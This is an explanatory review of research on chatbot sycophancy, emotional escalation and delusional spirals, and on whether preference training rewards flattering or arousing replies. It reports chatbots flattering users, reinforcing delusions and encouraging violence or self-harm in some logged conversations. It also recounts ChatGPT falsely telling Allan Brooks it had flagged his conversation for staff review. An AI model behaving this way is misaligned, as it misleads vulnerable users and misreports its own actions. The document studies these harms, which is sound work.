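The audit's percentages probably don't carry over to assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. Many of the replies came from characters that people had chosen for role play, and general assistants don't normally act out physical gestures such as grabbing a user's arm. People also tend to use general assistants for other purposes. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a survey in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Emotional bonds with a chatbot were most common among those aged 25 to 34, but fewer than 10% of that group felt one.

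It is harder to tell whether commercial pressure is to blame. Flourish sold nothing and produced no manipulative replies, which fits that explanation. But Chai, which had both adverts and paid extras, used the tactics less than half as often as Replika, which had no adverts. The audit can't show whether a company wrote the tactics into its instructions, trained the model on engagement, or let it imitate clingy characters from fiction. A general assistant could pick up similar habits in either of the last two ways without anyone intending it.

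The experiments are a better guide to general assistants than the audit is, because their participants were ordinary adults who had known Jessie for as little as five minutes. The most effective tactic does not require a romantic persona. An assistant that has just helped with a resignation email could add, "There's one line in there your manager will notice. Want to know which?" The user might stay for the same reason participants stayed with Jessie, although the researchers introduced Jessie as a companion and did not test a general assistant.

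The findings on grief also apply to general assistants, but more weakly. Negative posts rose by 13 percentage points for ChatGPT and 25 for Replika. Some people treat general assistants as partners, and *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on more than 41,000 posts and comments from a single Reddit forum, r/MyBoyfriendisAI. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that both kinds of product encourage emotional reliance, even in people who mainly want practical help. They base this on existing research and did not compare the two kinds directly. Repeating the farewell audit on general assistants, with 200 goodbyes each, would be an inexpensive first step toward a direct comparison.

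## How does sycophancy feed emotional escalation?

Sycophancy could contribute to escalation, a rise in arousal over successive turns. A chatbot that takes an angry user's side may make them angrier, and one that confirms a frightening idea may leave them more afraid. But agreement and arousal can vary separately, as the replies about the resignation email showed. Suppose another user writes, "My neighbour keeps blocking my drive, so last night I let his tyres down. He had it coming."

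| | Low expressed arousal | High expressed arousal |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees** | "That's understandable. You'd already asked him to stop, and this was a proportionate way to make your point." | "YES! He had it coming! Nobody gets to walk all over you like that!" |
| **Disagrees** | "It's maddening to be blocked in. Letting his tyres down was still wrong, and he may need the car in an emergency. I'd tell him today and lend him a pump." | "No!! What were you thinking? Someone could get hurt! Go round there and own up right NOW!" |

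Both replies that agree with the user are sycophantic, because the user did something wrong and possibly dangerous. The quiet one may do more harm because it reads like a considered judgement. The heated disagreement is honest but could easily start an argument.

The main studies of everyday advice scored replies for agreement but not for arousal, so it is unclear how often agreement and high arousal occur together in practice.

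### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of conduct. On average, the models explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48 points higher. On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, the models endorsed the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions, including forging a supervisor's signature.

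These rates cover only replies that took a clear stand. The median model took one on 885 of the 3,027 general questions, so the rates don't show that chatbots side with the user in nearly nine out of ten answers overall. When the researchers included the vaguer replies, the models still endorsed users more often than people did.

Much of this agreement seems to be calm. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the models rarely told users they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The researchers did not count how many replies had this tone, but the example shows that a search for exclamation marks would miss some serious sycophancy.

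### More certain and less sorry

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on 2,405 Americans. In two experiments, people imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much approving replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with disapproving ones.

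| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

People also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined conflict. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

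The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. In the live chats, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and the other to treat it as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers also assigned the chatbot's stance at random, so it must have criticised some people who had behaved well.

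The experiments show that agreement hardens people's views of a conflict, which might keep an argument going. But none of them measured arousal, and a person can be certain and unapologetic while calm, so the results don't show that agreement makes anyone more agitated.

The first experiment in Cheng and colleagues' preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), also varied the tone of the replies. GPT-4o rewrote each message in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend while keeping the content the same. The friendly tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to solve the problem. This is a serious objection to relying on calmer wording, although the two styles differed in warmth and informality and were not designed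 to differ in arousal.

### Training a model to be warm

Friendliness may still make a model more likely to agree with its user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this at the Oxford Internet Institute in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies more warmly without changing their meaning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and four smaller open models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

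According to the paper's abstract, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. On plain questions, the gap averaged 7.4 points and was largest in medicine, at 8.6 points. It grew to 11 points when users added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France.

The researchers also added statements of emotion to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. If the user's arousal were driving the errors, anger should have had a larger effect than sadness. Valence alone can't explain the pattern either, since anger is also unpleasant. The warm models may have treated sadness as a request for comfort and avoided contradicting the user. But a single added statement only weakly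 simulates a furious person, and the test doesn't show what happens after twenty angry messages.

Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the five models on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. For those three models, this rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause of the warm models' errors. But the researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in ways other than warmth, so the comparison doesn't isolate warmth as the cause.

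One possible difference is in the rewriting instructions, which the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reproduces. The instructions were to reassure users and validate their feelings, and a model that learns to validate feelings may go on to validate claims. The replies also had to be gently comforting and contain no emoji, so the researchers weren't trying to make them more agitated.

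The warm models could still sound lively. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the work, quotes one that used an exclamation mark and called it "fascinating" that coughing could bring relief during a heart attack. Nobody scored the replies for arousal, but the results suggest that a model trained to calm users with a soft, reassuring manner could also learn to give false reassurance.

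### When users push back

In ordinary use, sycophancy varies with the subject and with how the user responds. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09).

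In one form of sycophancy that Anthropic describes, a chatbot hears only one side of the story and agrees that the user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. That could make a hurt user furious, even if the chatbot says it calmly.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against its answers, and in 9% of the others. Users pushed back more often about relationships (21%) than about other subjects (15%). If people who push back tend to be more worked up, arousal may cause sycophancy as well as result from it. That would create a loop in which an upset user presses for agreement, gets it and feels more justified in being upset. Anthropic's grader did not score arousal, though, and people can push back calmly.

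The 9% isn't comparable with the Science paper's figures because Anthropic sampled all kinds of personal guidance, including cases where the user was right, and used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. Anthropic then trained its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, on invented relationship conversations with the same kinds of pressure. It tested the model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier models had given in. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often. Anthropic doesn't claim that the training caused the improvement, because other things also changed between the models.

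### Three weeks with ChatGPT

The conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, is a well-documented case of a spiral that lasted for weeks. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the start to 6 May 2025, days after OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too flattering. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that over 21 days Brooks came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, which is ten hours a day even if spread over a month.

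Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws. These messages both confirmed a false belief and raised its stakes. Anyone who accepted the belief would have good reason to be alarmed and to work through the night, even if ChatGPT had described the danger calmly.

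Adler also ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed in its research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. The figures don't measure whether ChatGPT's tone became more frantic over the three weeks or how emotionally aroused Brooks felt.

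Brooks broke free with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. When he told ChatGPT to report itself, it assured him that it had flagged the conversation and that staff would review it as a "high-severity incident", but it had no way to flag conversations. The assurance may have eased his distress for a few hours, so a developer who tested only whether replies calm people could have approved it. Milton reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

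Agreement can also inflame anger. Nolan describes the case of Alex Taylor, who had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders and came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. When he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood", its first replies appeared to encourage his delusion and anger. Its safety filters then triggered replies meant to calm him and persuade him to seek help. Police shot him dead the same day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

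### Delusional conversations at larger scale

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as a user's delusional thinking or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. Its labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own.

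More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one marker of sycophancy. That figure overstates how often the chatbots flattered users, because one common marker was summarising what the user had said, which good listeners also do. More worryingly, the chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. This correlation doesn't establish that romantic messages prolong conversations, because people who are already attached to a chatbot may be both more romantic and slower to leave.

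Chatbots often responded dangerously when users expressed violent thoughts, which happened in 82 messages. In the paper's main analysis, chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in a sixth, though one passage puts encouragement or assistance at 17%. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot agreed with him in heated language, suggesting that he try to bring her back first and telling him that if he still wanted to burn them, he should do it with her as "retribution incarnate".

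When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%.

None of the 28 codes measures arousal. The study also had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without harm, so it can't show which behaviours cause a spiral. About four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o, but the problem also occurs in other models. *DelusionEval* gave other models 589 conversation histories from 18 users who had experienced such spirals and compared the models' next replies. Some harmful behaviours were less common in larger and more recent models, but rates remained high and did not fall steadily.

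### Mania, psychosis and OpenAI's estimates

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, or false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and elated or irritable mood, usually with little sleep, so high arousal is part of the condition. *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* (Wong) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from a manic user in 48 hours, an average of about one every two minutes. Losing sleep can worsen mania, so even calm and accurate replies could have done harm by keeping the conversation going.

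Clinical accounts often describe a gradual decline. The blog post *We Build Around It* summarises a series of 20 cases, 15 of which involved grandiosity, an inflated sense of one's importance or powers. In at least nine, people began with practical tasks, moved on to personal and philosophical questions, and then lost touch with reality. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Case reports can't establish whether the chatbot caused an episode or whether the person was already becoming manic and began using it all night as a result.

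A false belief can also be dangerous when the user shows no sign of agitation. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes how ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% show signs of suicidal intent, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though the groups may overlap.

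These are estimates of how many people show signs, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Any population of 800 million includes many people with psychosis. The first figure also combines psychosis with mania, so it doesn't measure how many of those users were in a state of high arousal. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good.

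### Testing escalation with a simulated user

*Spiral-Bench*, a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech, tries to provoke these behaviours before real users encounter them. The open model Kimi-K2 plays a highly suggestible user who chats with the model under test. A third model reads the transcripts and logs each protective or risky behaviour. The tested model scores better for pushing back, de-escalating and steering the user somewhere safer, and worse for escalating, flattering, reinforcing a delusion, giving harmful advice and claiming to be conscious.

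Spiral-Bench consists of 30 conversations of 20 turns each, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. The article reports that when the test launched in August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the scores are better evidence of how widely models can differ than of how today's models behave. An overall score also can't show how much a model escalates, because a model can lose points for quietly endorsing a delusion.

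Spiral-Bench uses a simulated user, Kimi-K2, so it leaves out most of what makes escalation dangerous, such as lost sleep, family quarrels and spent savings. Its twenty-turn conversations are also very short compared with Brooks's three weeks. The simulated user affects the results too. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well in *AI-induced psychosis* (2025), a separate test with different simulated patients.

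*LLM Spirals of Delusion* used Kimi-K2 in the same role to audit GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some through ChatGPT's website and some through the API, which developers use to build their own products. Two research assistants and GPT-5 gave every turn separate scores for escalation, de-escalation, sycophancy and delusion reinforcement. On the website, GPT-5 showed less escalation, sycophancy and delusion reinforcement than GPT-4o. Results differed greatly between the website and the API, so automated tests that use only the API may not reflect what most people encounter.

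Separate scores are an improvement because they let researchers check whether escalation rises after a chatbot agrees. But GPT-5 improved on all three, so comparing the two models can't show which change would matter most to a human user.

### False beliefs or raised arousal?

Harm from false beliefs and harm from high arousal need different remedies. The woman who stopped her medication needed a chatbot that told her the truth, and a calmer one would not have helped. Someone whose employer really has withheld their wages needs no correction, but a chatbot that makes them angrier could lead them to send a threat they regret. Brooks's belief was alarming, so correcting it would probably have calmed him too.

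Correcting a user can also raise arousal, at least at first. The user whose neighbour had a flat tyre may resent being told they were wrong, just as people in Cox and colleagues' experiment resented a chatbot that gave them orders. Reducing sycophancy therefore will not necessarily make users calmer.

None of these studies separates the two harms. An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning people to one of the four kinds of reply in the table about the neighbour, then asking how aroused they feel. The results below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 is most aroused.

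| | Calm wording | Heated wording | Effect of heated wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agrees** | 5.0 | 6.2 | +1.2 |
| **Disagrees** | 4.8 | 5.2 | +0.4 |

In this example, heated wording raises arousal by 1.2 points when the reply agrees with the user and by 0.4 points when it disagrees. Statisticians call this 0.8-point difference an interaction, and it would be evidence that sycophancy amplifies the effect of an agitated tone. If the difference were zero, heated wording would have the same effect whether or not the reply agreed. Arousal is only 0.2 points higher after calm agreement than after calm disagreement, so sycophancy does little to agitate people here unless the wording is heated.

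The researchers should also ask people how sure they are that they did the right thing. If their certainty depends only on whether the reply agreed with them, calmer wording would leave them less agitated but just as convinced that the neighbour deserved it.

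## Does training on human preferences reward arousing replies?

RLHF could make assistants more excitable if the people who compare replies tend to choose the livelier one. In public data, they favour replies with a more positive tone. It is harder to tell whether they favour more arousing ones, because researchers have mostly scored replies for valence, flattery or engagement. Anthropic found that internal signs of arousal in one of its models decreased after training.

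### Votes for enthusiasm

On Chatbot Arena, people send the same message to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. In April 2025, the site published an analysis of how tone and emoji affect those votes. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned one of five labels to the chatbot's side of each conversation, with instructions to ignore the user's messages.

| Label | Definition given to the classifier | Against neutral replies |
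|---|---|---|
| Very positive | "Extremely enthusiastic, excited, highly encouraging, very cheerful" | Wins 64% of the time |
| Positive | "Friendly, supportive, pleasant, slightly cheerful" | Wins more often than it loses |
| Neutral | Calm, factual and objective, with "minimal emotion" | |
| Negative | Somewhat dismissive, critical or frustrated | Loses more often than it wins |
| Very negative | "Strongly dismissive, clearly critical, angry, sarcastic, significantly negative" | Wins 54% of the time |

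The labels run from unpleasant to pleasant, but the definitions at both ends describe high arousal. Very negative replies beat neutral replies 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time, though they would have come last if voters had cared only about pleasantness. Voters who liked strong emotion of either kind would produce this pattern.

Voters may also have preferred very negative replies because they had asked for them. Chatbot Arena suggests that many of these replies answered requests such as "Roast me". Someone who types that wants an insult, so their vote for one doesn't show how they would want a chatbot to discuss their divorce.

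A different problem is that the neutral label combines calm with "minimal emotion". The calm reply to the user with the resignation email ("You did good work, and there is a record of it") is low in arousal but also friendly and supportive, so the classifier could well have labelled it positive. A dry paragraph of facts would count as neutral. Neutral replies may therefore have lost because people dislike flat answers, and the analysis has no category for warm, calm ones.

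Cheerful replies may also have been better replies. To separate the two, the analysis built on a method from Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The site's rankings use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every chatbot a strength score and predicts each vote from the difference between two scores. Li and colleagues added differences in style to the prediction:

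P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + style weight × style difference)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. When the style terms included tone and emoji, positive tone kept a strong positive weight, while neutral and negative tone had negative weights. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

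This adjusts for how good each chatbot is on average but not for how good a particular answer is. A chatbot may sound most cheerful when it has just solved the user's problem. The 64% figure is a plain count of wins, so it is adjusted for neither.

### From a win rate to a change in the assistant

Suppose, despite all this, that 64% of people really do prefer the lively version of an otherwise identical reply. Reward models commonly use the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the preference translates directly into a gap in reward:

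Δr = ln(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 0.575

On the Elo scale used in chess, a 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36), or about 100 points. The 54% win rate of very negative replies over neutral ones corresponds to a gap of 0.16 in log-odds, or 28 Elo points.

RLHF then adjusts the assistant to earn more reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The drift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The size of the penalty is β. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal solution, which in this notation (theirs uses β for the inverse) is:

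π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Training changes the probability of reply y to message x from π₀ to π*. The reward is r, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Z(x) cancels out for two replies to the same message, so training multiplies the odds of the one with the higher reward by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. The table applies this to an assistant that gives the lively reply 20% of the time and the quiet one 80% before training.

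| Penalty β | Odds of the lively reply multiplied by | Share of lively replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 314 | 99% |

When the penalty is weak, training turns a preference shared by fewer than two in three raters into something the assistant does almost every time, even if those raters don't feel strongly about it.

Real training has a weaker effect than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that a developer can set the probability of every possible reply separately, but real training adjusts one set of parameters for all messages, with limited computing power. Reward models also learn from a finite number of comparisons and may capture only part of the tone gap. Tone is also only one of the things a developer rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users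 like the answer among the things its reward signals have to cover. If the tone gap in the combined reward were only a tenth of its original size, the multiplier at β = 0.1 would fall from 314 to 1.8.

But the errors don't all favour mild replies. An assistant can produce replies that a flawed reward model scores far too highly, and training will then make those replies more likely.

The calculation also assumes that each tone has a fixed value, and the votes are slight evidence against this. Very positive replies beat negative ones 78% of the time and neutral ones 64% of the time, which implies that neutral replies should beat negative ones about 67% of the time. The same calculation with the very negative replies' win rates implies 61%. The mismatch may be chance, but it would also be expected if anger wins votes in a roast and loses them elsewhere. A reward model's input includes the user's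 message, so it can learn that distinction.

Shapira and colleagues' analysis covers any trait that can be scored. When optimisation is weak, the trait's average changes by roughly the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by β. Training therefore makes an assistant more arousing if, among the replies it might give before training, the more arousing ones tend to receive higher rewards.

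Shapira and colleagues tested whether training on human preferences rewards agreement. For each question in which the user had stated or hinted at a mistaken belief, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. The more answers the model wrote, the more often the chosen answer was sycophantic on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and the less often on the others. They did not score arousal, but the same test would work with an arousal score in place of the agreement label.

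### Tone in the data that trains reward models

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the tone of preferred and rejected replies in PRISM and UltraFeedback, two public datasets widely used for training. Preferred replies were more positive in both. The gap was larger in PRISM, which records people's choices, than in UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4.

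They scored tone with VADER, a word-list tool that measures valence. VADER also raises a positive score when it finds exclamation marks or capitals, so some of the gap might come from these rather than from kinder words, and the scores don't separate the two.

A third dataset shows almost no preference for positive tone. Anthropic's hh-rlhf contains about 169,000 pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, from early work on making assistants helpful and harmless. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found slightly more joy and love in the chosen replies and slightly more anger in the rejected ones. Joy and anger can both be high in arousal, so the difference is mainly in valence. The correlation between sentiment and being chosen was only about 0.017, so the chosen replies were more positive by roughly 0.03 standard deviations.

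That figure may understate what raters wanted. Most of the variation in sentiment probably comes from the subject, since replies about funerals differ from replies about birthdays. A correlation across the whole dataset mixes this variation with the difference between two replies to the same message. Comparing each pair of replies to the same message would be a fairer test.

In one pair from the dataset, raters chose the more calming answer. A user says they feel much better when they get drunk. In the rejected reply, the assistant says it is glad they are enjoying their alcohol. In the chosen one, it suggests that they may be drinking to cope with stress and offers deep breaths or mindfulness instead. Oprea and Bâra found that the words "mindfulness" and "breaths" raised the chosen reply's score in their reward model. The chosen reply is also more responsible, so the raters may have cared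 about the drinking and not the tone. Still, a reward model trained on enough pairs like this could come to favour explicit calming.

### Substance, flattery and liveliness

A large recent set of comparisons suggests that raters are less swayed by flattery than many fear. For Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, 23,707 people in the UK and US talked to pairs of anonymous models about whatever mattered to them and cast 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models. Language models scored the conversations for features such as how well the chatbot achieved the user's goal, how much it flattered them and how long its answers were.

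Replies won on substance about 2.5 times as often as they won on length or flattery, but the odds ratios show that flattery still helped. Each ratio is the factor by which a reply's odds of winning change when it scores one standard deviation higher than its rival on that feature.

| Feature | All votes pooled | After adjusting for each model's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
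| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

About 60% of the apparent reward for sycophancy came from differences between models. With the models' overall strength held fixed, the remaining reward for sycophancy in users' votes is an odds ratio of 1.12. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn the larger odds ratio, 1.33. At β = 0.1, the ideal formula turns an odds ratio of 1.12 into a multiplier of about 3, and one of 1.33 into about 17.

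Differences between models could also have inflated the 64% on Chatbot Arena. If they accounted for 60% of the advantage here too, the true preference for very positive over neutral replies would be nearer 56%, and the multiplier at β = 0.1 would be 10 instead of 314. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published that breakdown for tone, but it shows how much the multiplier could change if the win rate were adjusted for differences between models.

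The closest measure to arousal in HUMAINE is "engagement", which had an odds ratio of 1.31 after adjusting for model strength and 1.23 after also adjusting for substance. Models that reason at length before answering scored very well for helpfulness and completeness but ranked in the bottom half overall. According to Prolific, they come across as careful and clinical, while people prefer an answer that "feels alive". That might mean excitement, but it might equally mean a well-chosen question or a sense that the chatbot has understood, either of which is possible in a calm reply.

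Results from one group of raters don't always hold for another. Li and colleagues found that length was the most influential element of style on Chatbot Arena, whereas longer answers did slightly worse in HUMAINE. A developer would need to check its own data to see whether its raters prefer arousing replies.

### Could the raters' own mood matter?

Raters' preferences may also depend on their own state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that paid raters under prolonged strain, such as from reading about abuse and suicide all day, may come to prefer replies that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate them unconditionally and mirror the user's emotion. If so, the training data would record preferences caused by the raters' distress as judgements about quality.

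Adding more raters would not necessarily solve this, because it averages out random differences in mood but not a shift in the same direction. In one example, strain affects a fifth of the ratings and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply. This raises the validating reply's share of choices from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the reward gap and, at β = 0.1, more than triples the odds of the validating reply.

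Every number in that example is illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who do related but different work. The hypothesis also doesn't clearly predict higher arousal, because a reply that mirrors panic is agitated but one that mirrors grief is subdued. Researchers could start by checking whether an individual rater's choices change over a long shift, but companies rarely publish the records needed to do this.

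### Training on what users do

Some developers learn from their own users as well as from paid raters. The companion app Chai was an early example. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), by Chai's researchers, describes a reward model that learned from signs of engagement, such as whether people kept talking, and chose among candidate replies. Such a model will favour arousing replies if they keep people talking, and quiet ones if those work better. In a later audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Chai gave manipulative answers to goodbyes less often than most of the companion apps. If Chai still used this kind of training, then it doesn't have to lead to emotional pressure.

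OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows that a modest addition can upset the balance. On 24 April, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. None of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

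By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI said that, besides flattering people, the faulty model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

OpenAI's summary is the clearest statement from a developer that a training change made an assistant stir people up, but OpenAI did not publish measurements of users' anger or of the arousal in the replies. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. It did not report a test that removed the thumbs-up signal alone.

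Thumbs-up buttons may cause particular trouble because the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes training more sycophantic, since people who hold a mistaken belief will reward answers that agree with it. Anger may have a similar effect. A paid rater who reads about a stolen promotion can judge the advice calmly, but the person who lost the promotion rates it while furious, and may feel understood only by a reply that expresses the same anger. Nobody has tested whether anger affects ratings in this way. Training on users' ratings could also teach an assistant to manipulate those users.

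### Anthropic's model moved the other way

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less excitable as its developer trained it, which suggests that preference training does not always favour arousal.

They obtained a pattern, or emotion vector, for each emotion in four steps:

1. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, 205,200 stories in all.
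2. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it read each story. They skipped the first 49 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the emotion might not yet be apparent.
3. They averaged the activity over all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. What remained was specific to that emotion.
4. They removed the main patterns of activity that also appeared in emotionally neutral conversations.

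The resulting vectors formed something like Russell's circle. The direction along which they differed most correlated with people's ratings of valence at 0.81, across the 45 emotions with ratings. The direction along which they differed second most correlated with arousal at 0.66.

The match with arousal is less secure. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model without assistant training. The correlation with arousal was about the same as in Claude, but it appeared only with the full set of emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) tested two smaller open models and found a correlation with arousal that reached 0.45 when one model had written the stories but stayed below 0.21 when the other had.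 The match with valence held up well in both studies.

To see what further training had changed, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the same messages to the pretrained model and the finished assistant, and measured activity just before each reply began. In the finished assistant, the vectors for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" were more active, and those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" were less active. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult messages, with a correlation of 0.90. The researchers describe this as a shift towards lower arousal and lower valence. Their interpretation depends largely on which emotions rose and fell, so some doubt about the arousal axis does not invalidate it.

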